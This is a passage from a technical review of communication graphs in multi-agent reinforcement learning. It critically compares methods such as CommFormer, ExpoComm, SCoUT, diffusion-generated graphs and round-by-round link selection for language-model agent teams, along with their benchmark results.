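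Agents that can win by following a fixed schedule of actions don't need their teammates' observations. On the four remaining maps, agents must observe the battle, but their own observations are nearly enough. Without messages, MAPPO wins 84% to 88% of games on three of these maps and at least 84% on corridor. CommFormer won fewer games on three of the four when its graph had fewer links, so the little evidence SMAC offers about communication probably comes from those three maps.

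The researchers call partial observability meaningful when one agent observes something that matters for another agent's choice and that the other agent neither knows nor can infer. The prey's position in the three-predator hunt meets this definition, but most of what a SMAC unit sees does not, because the units see far and largely see the same things. SMAC therefore tests whether a method can learn difficult joint manoeuvres, such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time. A communication graph may help with that, but good results on SMAC are weak evidence that the agents needed information from each other.

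Defenders of learned communication reasonably reply that it should be tested where agents have poor sight. CommFormer's lead of about 45 points over QMIX on the two maps with poor sight supports this. SMACv2 provides such a test. It randomises the units and their starting positions in every episode, and in its hardest setting only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it. The CommFormer, TGCNet and DG-MAPPO experiments of 2024 to 2026 still relied on original SMAC maps.

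Messages can also matter when agents see enough but have to act together. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced MARC, which forms messages with attention and trains them to help predict the agents' next observations. They tested it in a hunt where four agents chase two moving prey and the team loses points whenever one agent tries a capture alone. With a penalty of 0.5 per team member, teams that didn't communicate coped. At 0.75 and 1.0, only MARC and CommNet succeeded. Pina and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that communication is necessary at those penalties. In a similar hunt, DICG learned to cooperate under every penalty with a graph that only its critic used, so the difficulty may lie more in learning to attack together than in missing information.

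### One algorithm with two scores

Most papers compare a new method with baselines that were either rerun or copied from elsewhere, and this choice can decide the outcome. On MMM2, QMIX won somewhere between 40% and 60% of games in the TWG-Q experiments, but the CommFormer paper lists it at 88.3%. TWG-Q's median win rate was almost 90%, so its learned weights look like a large improvement over the first QMIX result and almost none over the second.

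MAPPO's scores on 6h_vs_8z differ even more. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report 8.95% after 10 million steps, a figure from the work that first proposed it. Shaik and colleagues, who copied the strongest published results for their baselines, report 88.4%. This gap of 79 points between two versions of the same algorithm, both without communication, is larger than almost any gain that researchers have credited to a graph on SMAC. It also changes the ranking, since IPPO's 60% is better than MAPPO's only if the lower figure is used.

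Part of such a gap can come from differences in training length. CommFormer trained for at most 20 million steps, while Shaik and colleagues trained for 40 million on two maps. In the satellite experiments of Dolan and colleagues, one baseline performed poorly until it was trained for longer, with nothing else changed. A win rate therefore means little without the number of training steps at which it was measured. The game version (Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used 4.6) and the amount of tuning can also matter.

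The traffic junction has the same problem at its easiest level, with at most five cars. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhang from the one behind TGCNet) measured a success rate of 71.5% for CommNet. The G2ANet paper reported 93.5%, although its cars could see only their own square, while those in the 2025 paper could also see the squares around them. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore much more informative than comparisons across papers, and those that change only the graph are the most informative.

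### A graph drawn by rule

If sparse communication helps a team, a fixed sparse graph might do as well as a learned one. *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* tests this idea with ExpoComm, a rule that links agents on a ring at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the static version, an agent uses all its links at every time step. In the one-peer version, it uses one link per step and cycles through the distances.

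With eight agents, numbered 0 to 7, the distances are 1, 2 and 4. The table shows how agent 0's observations spread through the one-peer version.

| Time step | Each agent sends to the agent | Agents that now have agent 0's information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 place ahead | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2 places ahead | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 4 places ahead | all eight |

The number of informed agents doubles each step. Every distance from 0 to 7 can be made in exactly one way by adding some of the numbers 1, 2 and 4, so information reaches each agent by exactly one route. It reaches agent 7 by 1 + 2 + 4. All eight agents send at once, which takes eight messages per step and 24 in total. A full broadcast takes 56 messages in a single step. The static version sends 24 messages per step and also needs three steps to reach agent 7, but agents 2 and 4 receive the information in the first step. The printed formula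 for the one-peer version would cycle through distances 1 and 2 only, but the text and the illustration include 4. With 100 agents, information reaches everyone in seven steps at 100 messages per step, compared with 9,900 messages for a full broadcast.

Although information spreads quickly, some of it is several steps old when it arrives, and each agent has to fit everything it has heard into one fixed-size vector. ExpoComm gives each agent a recurrent network or an attention block for combining messages over time, and adds a training task that makes the messages reflect the global state. Removing this memory hurt performance, and without the extra task, messages could even make decisions worse, so the graph alone does not explain ExpoComm's results.

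One test bed was infrastructure planning, where each agent looks after one component and chooses whether to inspect it, repair it or do nothing, and the team has to keep both the risk of failure and the expense low. The table gives the percentage improvement over an expert's rule, averaged over five seeds. In the random graphs and in ExpoComm, each agent sends one message per step. The random-graph teams also use ExpoComm's network and training, so comparing them with ExpoComm best isolates the effect of the graph.

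| Task | Agents | No messages (QMIX) | CommNet | Random graph | ExpoComm, one-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent wear | 50 | 26.4 | 26.1 | 24.9 | 27.3 |
| Correlated wear | 50 | 24.8 | 26.1 | 34.6 | 43.8 |
| Offshore wind farm | 50 | 62.5 | 53.7 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| Independent wear | 100 | 12.9 | −65.9 | 21.9 | 27.3 |
| Correlated wear | 100 | −40.2 | −82.8 | −65.1 | 19.2 |
| Offshore wind farm | 100 | 65.6 | 34.7 | 66.7 | 65.3 |

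Messages helped most when wear was correlated, probably because one component's condition then reveals something about the others. They hardly mattered on the wind farm, and with 100 agents the random graph came out slightly ahead. CommNet's average over the whole team did worse than no communication on all three tasks with 100 agents. On the task with correlated wear and 100 agents, the spreads range from 24 to 96 points, so the order of the methods there is uncertain.

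These results favour sparse graphs over full ones, and a well-designed rule over random links. They don't cover learned graphs, because the researchers left out CommFormer, which needed more than 40 GB of graphics memory on these tasks. They tested it only in grid-world games with 20 to 64 agents, and only where it fitted in memory. ExpoComm did best in most of those scenarios, where the researchers had shortened the agents' sight to make communication useful.

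ExpoComm treats all agents alike, an acknowledged limitation. A rule-based graph cannot route a scout's report directly to the one unit that needs it, but a learned graph could. When Hu and colleagues compared CommFormer with ten random graphs on SMAC maps, the learned graph reached the top level of performance every time. Nobody has made the same comparison with an exponential graph on a task where agents have different roles.

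### Groups that follow usefulness

Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026), in *SCoUT*, let large teams learn whom to address. Every ten time steps during training, SCoUT uses the Gumbel trick to divide each agent's membership among a few groups. The affinity of two agents is the overlap of their memberships:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{g} Y_{ig}\, Y_{jg}$$

Here $Y_{ig}$ is agent $i$'s share in group $g$. Suppose there are two groups, and agents 1, 2 and 3 have shares (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). Agent 1's affinity is 0.74 with agent 2 and 0.18 with agent 3. SCoUT adds the logarithm of each affinity to agent 1's score for that recipient. If the scores are otherwise equal, agent 1 is about four times as likely to write to agent 2 as to agent 3. An extra critic estimates how useful a message between any two agents would be, and training moves the affinities towards those estimates.

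After training, SCoUT discards the groups and the critics. Each agent decides on its own whether to send a message and to whom, without a central coordinator, and sends at most one message per step. This actually reduces communication, unlike most methods that learn which links to keep.

Vora and colleagues compared SCoUT with one-peer ExpoComm, CommFormer and independent learning in a grid-world battle with 20, 64, 81 and 100 agents a side, training for up to 4 million steps. SCoUT won every test game. ExpoComm won none with 20 agents and 95% to 96% at the larger sizes. CommFormer and the independent learners won none at any size. With 81 and 100 agents, CommFormer had completed only about 50% and 35% of its training after six days, so its failures there also reflect computing time. ExpoComm's failure with 20 agents is probably due to a difference in set-up or tuning, since its own paper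 used the same game at that size and reports strong results overall.

In a second game, agents have to surround evaders, which takes four pursuers in open space. The table shows the percentage of evaders caught.

| Method | 20 pursuers | 60 pursuers | 100 pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 94 | 89 | 88 |
| Without credit for single messages | 72 | 28 | 58 |
| Without groups | 57 | 14 | 41 |
| ExpoComm, one-peer | 86 | 62 | 69 |

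The learned method beat the rule at every size, the best evidence so far that a learned choice of partners can help a large team. The cause remains uncertain because removing the groups also removes the critic that depends on them, and that critic may be what stabilises training. The ablations also don't include a SCoUT team that doesn't communicate. The independent learners in the battle can't serve as that comparison because they used Q-learning instead of PPO.

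### Fewer messages in the right order

Zhang, Cheng and their co-authors tested another property of the graph, the order in which information travels. Their method learns a directed acyclic graph, in which links never form a loop. Upstream agents share their observations and chosen actions, which downstream agents take into account before acting. The number of communication rounds needed equals the graph's depth, which is the length of its longest path. If agent 1 sends to agent 2 and agent 2 to agent 3, the depth is 2.

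Five agents hunted prey on a 10×10 grid. In one version the agents were all alike, and in the other some had to find the prey and others had to capture it. The last column of the table shows messages divided by steps for the mixed-role version.

| Method | Alike: steps | Alike: messages | Mixed: steps | Mixed: messages | Mixed: messages per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned acyclic graph | 16.3 | 98 | 20.4 | 138 | 6.8 |
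| HetNet | 14.3 | 249 | 25.9 | 435 | 16.8 |
| MAGIC | 13.5 | 331 | 38.8 | 1,257 | 32.4 |
| IC3Net | 25.6 | 343 | 52.6 | 842 | 16.0 |

The researchers describe their acyclic graph as better overall than every baseline. Among agents with mixed roles, it did finish fastest and use the fewest messages. Among identical agents, MAGIC and HetNet finished sooner, but the acyclic graph used less than half as many messages. This supports the defenders' argument that a learned graph can be useful because it reduces communication, even where it doesn't raise the score.

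An ablation kept the number of learned links but shuffled the order of communication. This made almost no difference to identical agents but severely slowed the mixed team. Since the number of links was the same, the slowdown must come from the change in order. A learned graph seems most useful when agents have different roles, unlike the 25 marines on a large SMAC map.

### Whether agents act on what they hear

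Research on emergent communication, the study of signals that agents invent during training, separates two things that a rising score can hide. An agent signals if its messages depend on what it has observed or is about to do. An agent listens if the messages it receives change its behaviour. For a sender $j$ and a receiver $i$, one can write these as

$$I(m_j; o_j) > 0 \quad \text{(signalling)}, \qquad \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i, m) \neq \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i, m') \quad \text{(listening)}$$

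where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are unrelated, and $m$ and $m'$ are two messages that the receiver could get. In the hunt, predator 1 may send the prey's position at every step while predator 2 walks the same search pattern regardless. Predator 1 then signals, but nobody listens. The listener that learned to ignore the speaker in the experiment by Lowe and colleagues had this problem.

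Retraining a team without a channel does not settle whether the channel improves cooperation, because the two teams learned differently. A more direct test keeps a trained team fixed, replaces its messages with messages from another game, and checks whether actions and scores change. None of the main ablations in the earlier sections did this. Researchers usually plotted the learned weights or links and interpreted them in a way that fit the task.

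Several newer measures describe only the sender's side. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang and colleagues) measures how spread out the values within a message are and how similar different agents' messages are. Low scores on both are supposed to mean compact messages and specialised roles. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Zhong, 2025) adds a third measure, which relates task success to the amount of communication. If every agent always sent its own number, written as a single 1 among zeros, the messages would be compact and completely different from one another but would carry no information about the task.

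Adding the two message measures to the training objective raised CommNet's success on the easy junction from 71.5% to 99.8% and TarMAC's from 79.4% to 97.6%. Four of the five methods converged faster, but TarMAC took 1,500 epochs to converge instead of 480.

The argument behind MARC has a similar gap. Pina and colleagues prove that knowing past messages as well as past observations cannot increase uncertainty about the next observation. This is true of any extra information, even random noise, and the proof does not cover what the receiver does. Their plots of learned messages show that a trained agent sends distinct vectors at different moments, which is again signalling.

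SCoUT's credit rule comes closer to listening. Suppose agent $i$ sends a message to agent $j$. A critic $V$ predicts the value of $j$'s situation with everything $j$ received, $m^j$, and again with $i$'s message taken out, $m^{j \setminus i}$. The difference is $i$'s credit:

$$A_i = V(s, m^j) - V(s, m^{j \setminus i})$$

If the critic's two predictions are 5.0 and 4.2, the message gets a credit of 0.8, and if they are equal, it gets none. Removing this rule cut the catch rate with 40 pursuers from 93% to 18%, so training does benefit from identifying which message helped. The credit still depends on the critic's predictions, which can be wrong about whether the receiver will react.

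The clearest evidence that agents use the messages they receive comes from a small task they could not solve without communicating. In *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker that knows the goal and a listener that has to walk to it on an 8×8 grid. The goal was always one of six squares, some far more common than others, and training penalised long messages. The listener reached the goal every time. The speaker's messages averaged 0.25 bits for the most common goal and 15.98 bits for the rarest.

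The learned code used shorter messages for common goals and averaged 4.75 bits, which Kapoor and colleagues compare with the six bits needed to name any of 64 squares. But only six squares occurred as goals, and a programmer could have written a fixed code that told them apart with three bits.

Defenders can also argue that a graph is useful if it makes learning easier, even if trained agents hardly rely on the messages. MAGIC's gain in football, where every player already sees the whole pitch, may be an example. But if this is the benefit, the team may not need a communication channel after training. DICG did better on most tasks when only its critic used the graph.

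### Range, bandwidth, noise and loss

Most experiments assume that every message arrives on time, complete and without errors. The survey by Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues found few tests under realistic conditions. It also lists the largest team used with each method, which shows that the tests of faulty channels used small teams.

| Limit on the channel | Methods tested | Largest team among them |
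|---|---|---|
| Limited range | 7 | 60 |
| Limited bandwidth | 1 (HetNet) | 10 |
| Noisy messages | 2 (MAGEC, HetGPPO) | 6 |
| Lost messages | 1 (MAGEC) | 6 |

MAGEC is a method for robots that patrol a network of places, and HetGPPO lets robots with different abilities learn separate policies. Both link agents that are close enough to communicate, rather than learning which links to keep, so the evidence on noise and loss covers graphs based on distance.

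In 2026, Shaik and colleagues tested the effect of range using DG-MAPPO, a method whose agents train and act without a central critic and pass messages from neighbour to neighbour. They reduced the range from nine units to four on two hard SMAC maps and varied how many links a message could cross within one time step.

| Map | Range 9 | Range 4, one link | Range 4, half the team size | Range 4, team size |
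|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z, % won | 95.0 | 77.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| MMM2, % won | 98.9 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 93.1 |

Shortening the range lowered scores by 6 to 18 points. Relaying recovered some of that loss, but its gains are smaller than the spreads, which run up to 10 points. The paper describes the limit both as a communication range and as a sight range, so it is also unclear what else changed. The researchers did not rerun MAPPO with the shorter range, and its copied scores of 88.4% and 81.8% come from agents with normal sight, so the table cannot show how much the messages helped.

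Work on bandwidth has gone further. A message in these experiments is usually a list of 32-bit numbers. Kapoor and colleagues let the agents learn how precise each number should be. The sender adds a little random noise to a number and sends the index of the grid step that the result falls in. The receiver takes the middle of that step and subtracts the same noise, which it knows because the agents' random number generators are synchronised. With a step width of 0.2 and noise of 0.05, a value of 0.73 becomes 0.78 and falls in step 3. The receiver computes 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Over many draws, the received number behaves like the original plus independent noise, so gradients pass through unchanged.

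For a number $z$ and step width $\delta$, training penalises a smooth estimate of the message length in bits:

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{2|z|}{\delta} + 1\right)$$

This gives about 3 bits for 0.73 and 0.4 bits for 0.03, so agents learn to keep unimportant numbers close to zero. Kapoor and colleagues added the mechanism to IC3Net, TarMAC, GA-Comm and MAGIC and cut the number of bits by one to five orders of magnitude, usually with equal or better success. No sparse graph in the earlier sections reduces traffic nearly as much, since dropping 60% of the links reduces it by a factor of 2.5.

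In nearly every environment, a plain transformer trained with the same mechanism but no special design for choosing partners was among the best methods for the number of bits it used. It had the highest success rate in the hard version of predator-prey. The confidence intervals on the hardest tasks are wide, but the result still counts against elaborate schedulers and gates, because a fully connected network that learned to shorten its messages did as well as networks that learned whom to address.

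In MARC's experiments, the sender shortens a message of ten numbers by rewriting it as a sum of cosine waves, a standard compression technique, and sending only some of the terms. Scores fell as compression increased, but agents could still learn. On one of the two tasks tested with value decomposition networks (VDN), a simpler relative of QMIX, teams with compressed messages still did far better than silent ones. Pina and colleagues use "40% compression" for a message cut from ten numbers to six, but their captions describe messages compressed to 40% of the original size, so it is hard to tell how much bandwidth a given score required. They give lost and dropped messages as a motivation, but every shortened message arrives in their experiments.

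In a sparse graph such as the eight-agent ring, a single lost message could delay information to half the agents. If agent 0's message to agent 1 is lost at the first step, agents 1, 3, 5 and 7 still lack the information after step 3, because their only route ran through agent 1. They receive it at step 4, when every agent again sends one place ahead. This one-step delay hardly matters when scheduling repairs, but in a battle the information could arrive too late.

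## Generated graphs and language-model agents, 2024–2026

The methods in the earlier sections learn a graph by scoring every possible link and then keeping, dropping or weighting it. In 2025, researchers began generating graphs step by step with denoising diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. They used it first for agents that learn from recorded games, and within months for teams of language models, where every message takes tokens to write and read.

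### Scrambling a graph and restoring it

Training starts from a collection of good graphs. In the simplest version, a program damages each graph step by step, switching every possible link on or off with a small probability $\beta$. After $t$ steps, a link is in its original state with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1 + (1-2\beta)^t\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this probability is 0.90 after one step, 0.66 after five and 0.51 after twenty, by which point little of the original graph remains. A network receives the damaged graph and the step number, and learns to estimate the probability that each link was in the original. To create a new graph, the program starts from random links and works backwards, using the network's estimates to sample a slightly less damaged graph at each step.

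Suppose a link is present at step 2, and the network estimates a 0.9 probability that it was in the original graph. If the original had the link, it was also present at step 1 with probability $0.81/(0.81+0.01) \approx 0.99$. If the original lacked it, the link switched exactly once, with equal probability at either step, so it was present at step 1 with probability 0.5. The program therefore keeps the link with probability $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.94$.

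The network reads the whole graph at every step, so its estimate for one link can depend on the others. If all the training graphs are stars, where one agent exchanges messages with everyone else, and a half-restored graph has many links to agent 3, the network raises its estimates for agent 3's remaining links. LTS-CG instead draws each link independently from its own probability.

Heat diffusion, as in CDC, spreads weight along a graph's links by a fixed equation, without changing the links. Denoising diffusion changes the links at random and trains a neural network to undo the changes.

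### Links and actions from recorded games

In offline MARL, agents learn from a fixed set of recorded games and cannot test new actions. They may learn to choose joint actions that the recordings hardly cover, with no reward feedback to correct them. Diffusion models suit this setting because they can reproduce several different good choices. If half the recorded football teams attack on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages them attacks through the middle, which none of the teams did.

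Most such models generate each agent's behaviour separately. *Graph Diffusion for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduced MCGD, which generates links and actions together. It represents the team as a sparse graph in which each node holds an agent's action and each link has a category, such as present or absent. Links switch category at random, as described above, but the odds of a switch depend on how similar the agents' observations are. The actions receive random noise whose shape depends on the agent's neighbours, whereas ordinary diffusion adds the same amount in every direction. A graph transformer learns to reverse the switching and the noise, and a critic's value estimates steer the restored actions towards high rewards.

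Zeng and colleagues found that MCGD outperformed earlier offline methods in the particle world, on SMAC and on simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents. It still did better when they changed the agents' speed or motor power after training, and by up to 14.2% when they disabled one agent. Removing either kind of diffusion lowered its results on SMAC.

The recordings contain no communication graph, however, so MCGD builds its clean graphs with a rule that links each agent to those with the most similar observations, and the network learns to restore these graphs. In the three-predator hunt, a predator that sees the prey and one that sees only empty squares have very different observations, so the rule would tend not to link them, although they have the most information to share with each other.

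Pimentel, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Conditioned Diffusion for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the graph fixed and use messages to steer the diffusion. Each agent generates a plan of its future observations and exchanges messages with its neighbours at every denoising step. A separate network then infers the actions needed to carry out the plan. On SMACv2, win rates for team compositions absent from the training data were between 7.4% and 221.4% higher than those of baselines without a central controller. These must be relative gains, since a win rate cannot rise by 221 percentage points, so the upper figure partly reflects a weak baseline. The method also requires many messages. With 20 links and ten denoising steps, one plan takes 200.

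Repeated denoising also slows training and play. *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that turns noise into an action in a single step. Each agent uses only its own observation, without a graph or messages, and the method performs comparably to leading offline methods. Offline tasks may therefore not require a generated graph.

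### When the messages are text

A team of language models is usually several copies of one model, each with its own role, such as programmer or tester. The agents answer in rounds, and a link from agent 1 to agent 2 means that agent 2 receives agent 1's latest answer in its input. Early designers fixed the links by hand, for example as a chain, a star or a debate in which every agent reads all the others' answers.

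Communication between language-model agents is easy to measure in tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write. If four agents each write a 500-token answer, a fully connected round adds 6,000 tokens of reading, and a chain adds 1,500. In GA-Comm and MAGIC, a coordinator had to collect every agent's observations before it could drop a link, so a sparse graph did not reduce traffic. In a language-model team, the coordinator can choose the links from the question alone, so each dropped link saves tokens.

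Training is harder with language-model agents because they exchange text, a sequence of discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass through it as they do through CommNet's numerical messages. Training also usually leaves the language models' weights unchanged. Learning therefore has to rely on the team's final score, much as IC3Net's gate did, and can change who reads a message but not what the message contains.

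### A graph for each question

G-Designer (2024) uses a graph network to generate the links for each question in a single pass. *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guided Topology Diffusion (GTD), which replaces the single pass with denoising. This Jiang is not the one behind DGN. The paper cites CommFormer and ExpoComm among its related work. The conference version (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the same title.

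GTD first runs teams with ordinary graphs, such as chains, stars and random graphs, on 50 training questions and records accuracy and token use. It uses these records to train two networks. A small graph attention network predicts how well a graph will do on a given question and how many tokens it will use. A graph transformer learns to denoise, using only the graphs that performed well.

Although Jiang and colleagues call this discrete diffusion, the noise is continuous. Present links start as 1 and absent links as −1, and the damaged graph at step $t$ is

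$$A_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, A_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \varepsilon$$

Here $A_0$ is the original graph, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 over 50 steps. When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, a present link has the value 0.71 before noise is added. A draw of $\varepsilon = -1.2$ changes this to −0.14, so the link looks more like an absent one.

For a new question, the graph transformer starts from pure noise. At each of the 50 steps, it estimates the clean graph, and GTD samples five candidate graphs from this estimate. The predictor estimates each candidate's accuracy $\hat u$ and token use $\hat c$, and GTD keeps the one with the highest $w_u \hat u - w_c \hat c$, where the weights $w_u$ and $w_c$ set the trade-off. For example, with $w_u = 1$, $w_c = 0.02$ and token use in thousands, a graph with 92% accuracy and 6,000 tokens would score 0.80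 and one with 90% accuracy and 3,000 tokens would score 0.84, so GTD would keep the second. The chosen graph replaces the estimate before the next step. The language models run only after the graph is finished.

The tests used teams of three or four agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table gives percentage accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and general knowledge (MMLU).

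| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 87.45 | 46.29 | 87.08 | 82.14 |
| Debate | 89.47 | 48.54 | 88.68 | 83.69 |
| G-Designer | 92.09 | 51.00 | 91.11 | 84.50 |
| GTD without the predictor | 88.42 | – | 87.19 | – |
| GTD | 94.14 | 54.07 | 91.46 | 84.58 |

GTD leads G-Designer by two to three points in mathematics, but by less than one of the 164 problems on HumanEval. Without the predictor, the denoising network did barely better than one model alone, and choosing candidates at random helped only a little (89.65% on GSM8K). Most of the gain therefore comes from the predictor, so diffusion may not be needed. Four agents have 12 possible one-way links, which allow at most 4,096 graphs, and three agents allow 64. A predictor this small could score them all, while GTD scores 250 candidates per question. The main ablations do not include this exhaustive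 search, which would become impractical for larger teams.

On the GSM8K test questions, GTD used about 4.8 million tokens and G-Designer used 15% more, or about 720,000 extra. Producing GTD's training data took about 400,000 tokens, which offsets more than half of that saving on a test of this size. Debate used over five times as many tokens as GTD, so the training data offsets only a small part of the saving over debate.

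Jiang and colleagues also examined agent failure, which older MARL experiments rarely tested, by making one agent give wrong answers on GSM8K. GTD's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.8%, while a fully connected team lost over two points and DyLAN, another adaptive method, lost nearly 13. They chose the failing agent at random from the non-critical agents, so the test did not cover failure of the agent at the centre of a sparse graph.

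A later method, *RADAR* (2026), also generates graphs by diffusion but guides the diffusion with effective size. This measure from social network analysis counts a node's neighbours and discounts those linked to each other.

### Links chosen round by round

GTD fixes the graph before the agents begin, so the links cannot change in response to what the agents write. ACTS, from *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), trains a QMIX-style learner to choose new links after every round. (This is not the Li who worked on DICG.) ACTS builds on Agent Q-Mix, an earlier 2026 method by several of the GTD researchers.

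All agents read each other in the first round. After each round, a small network updates each agent's memory $h_i$ from the agent's observation, its role and the messages it receives over the current links. Attention over these memories then gives every ordered pair of agents a score, as in TarMAC or DICG. Each agent picks the mode with the highest learned value. The modes are switching off, working alone, sending to everyone, receiving from everyone, and sending to or receiving from only the partners whose attention score is above average.

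In the selective sending mode, an agent sends only to partners whose scores are above average. The experiments used three agents, plus a node that combines their answers, so each agent has at most two possible partners. Exactly one of two partners is above average unless their scores are tied. For example, if agent 1 gives agent 2 a score of 0.7 and agent 3 a score of 0.3, the average is 0.5 and agent 1 sends only to agent 2. If agent 3 has switched off, agent 2's score is itself the average, so under the rule as printed agent 1 sends to nobody. The learned choice among partners is therefore much narrower in these tests than it would be in a larger team.

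Where QMIX uses a mixing network, ACTS computes the team value as an offset $b$ plus a weighted sum of the agents' values:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = b + \sum_i \beta_i\, Q_i(a_i), \qquad \beta_i \ge 0$$

ACTS computes the weights $\beta_i$ from the global state and from each agent's incoming and outgoing links, so the credit an agent gets depends on its place in the graph. The team's reward at the end is

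$$w_{\text{task}} R_{\text{task}} - w_{\text{tok}} \min\!\left(\frac{\text{tokens used}}{B},\, 1\right)$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the task score and $B$ is a token budget. This is close to the message penalties in Goldman and Zilberstein's model, except that tokens beyond the budget add no further penalty. The language models stay frozen, and no gradient passes through the choice of links.

Li and colleagues describe execution as decentralised, but the attention scores depend on every agent's memory. The memories are short vectors, so exchanging them takes far less communication than exchanging whole answers. The design resembles the scheme suggested earlier for TarMAC, in which agents compare short signatures before any agent sends a full message.

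The table gives average accuracy in per cent over nine benchmarks for two frozen language models.

| Method | How it chooses links | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | none | 57.77 | 56.79 |
| Debate | fixed | 58.96 | 54.91 |
| LangGraph | fixed workflow | 65.02 | 61.29 |
| G-Designer | once per question | 62.57 | 62.45 |
| GTD | once per question | 62.80 | 63.03 |
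| Agent Q-Mix | every round | 71.83 | 63.24 |
| ACTS | every round | 75.01 | 69.43 |

ACTS also used about 15% and 14% fewer tokens than Agent Q-Mix. With DeepSeek, debate did worse than a single model, much as CommNet's broadcasts hurt the medics in StarCraft. GTD's lead over G-Designer shrank to between 0.2 and 0.6 points, and with GPT-OSS both methods did worse than LangGraph's fixed workflow.

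Some of these gaps come from very few questions. With GPT-OSS, ACTS leads Agent Q-Mix by one problem on AIME 2025, one of the three 30-problem mathematics contests. Li and colleagues report averages over three runs, but every score on these contests corresponds to a whole number of problems, which averages of three runs would rarely produce.

The ablations have a similar problem. Replacing the graph-aware weights with QMIX's mixing network gave 71.83% and 63.24%, exactly Agent Q-Mix's scores on the two models, although this version should still have ACTS's learned partners and role information. Its token use differs from Agent Q-Mix's, so it is unclear which system produced the accuracy figures. Replacing learned partners with fixed ones is a clearer test of the links. It lowered accuracy by 2.5 and 3.3 points and raised token use by 36% and 54%.

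Messages helped more on some tasks than on others. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, ACTS with GPT-OSS raised accuracy from 20.0% for a single model to 46.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accuracy rose only from 42.4% to 43.2%. With DeepSeek, agents chose to switch off 4.2% of the time on HotpotQA and 21.3% of the time on the exam, so the learner did cut messages where they helped little. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much new information the agents can give each other. They infer that quantity from whether the team beats a single model, so the explanation partly restates the result.
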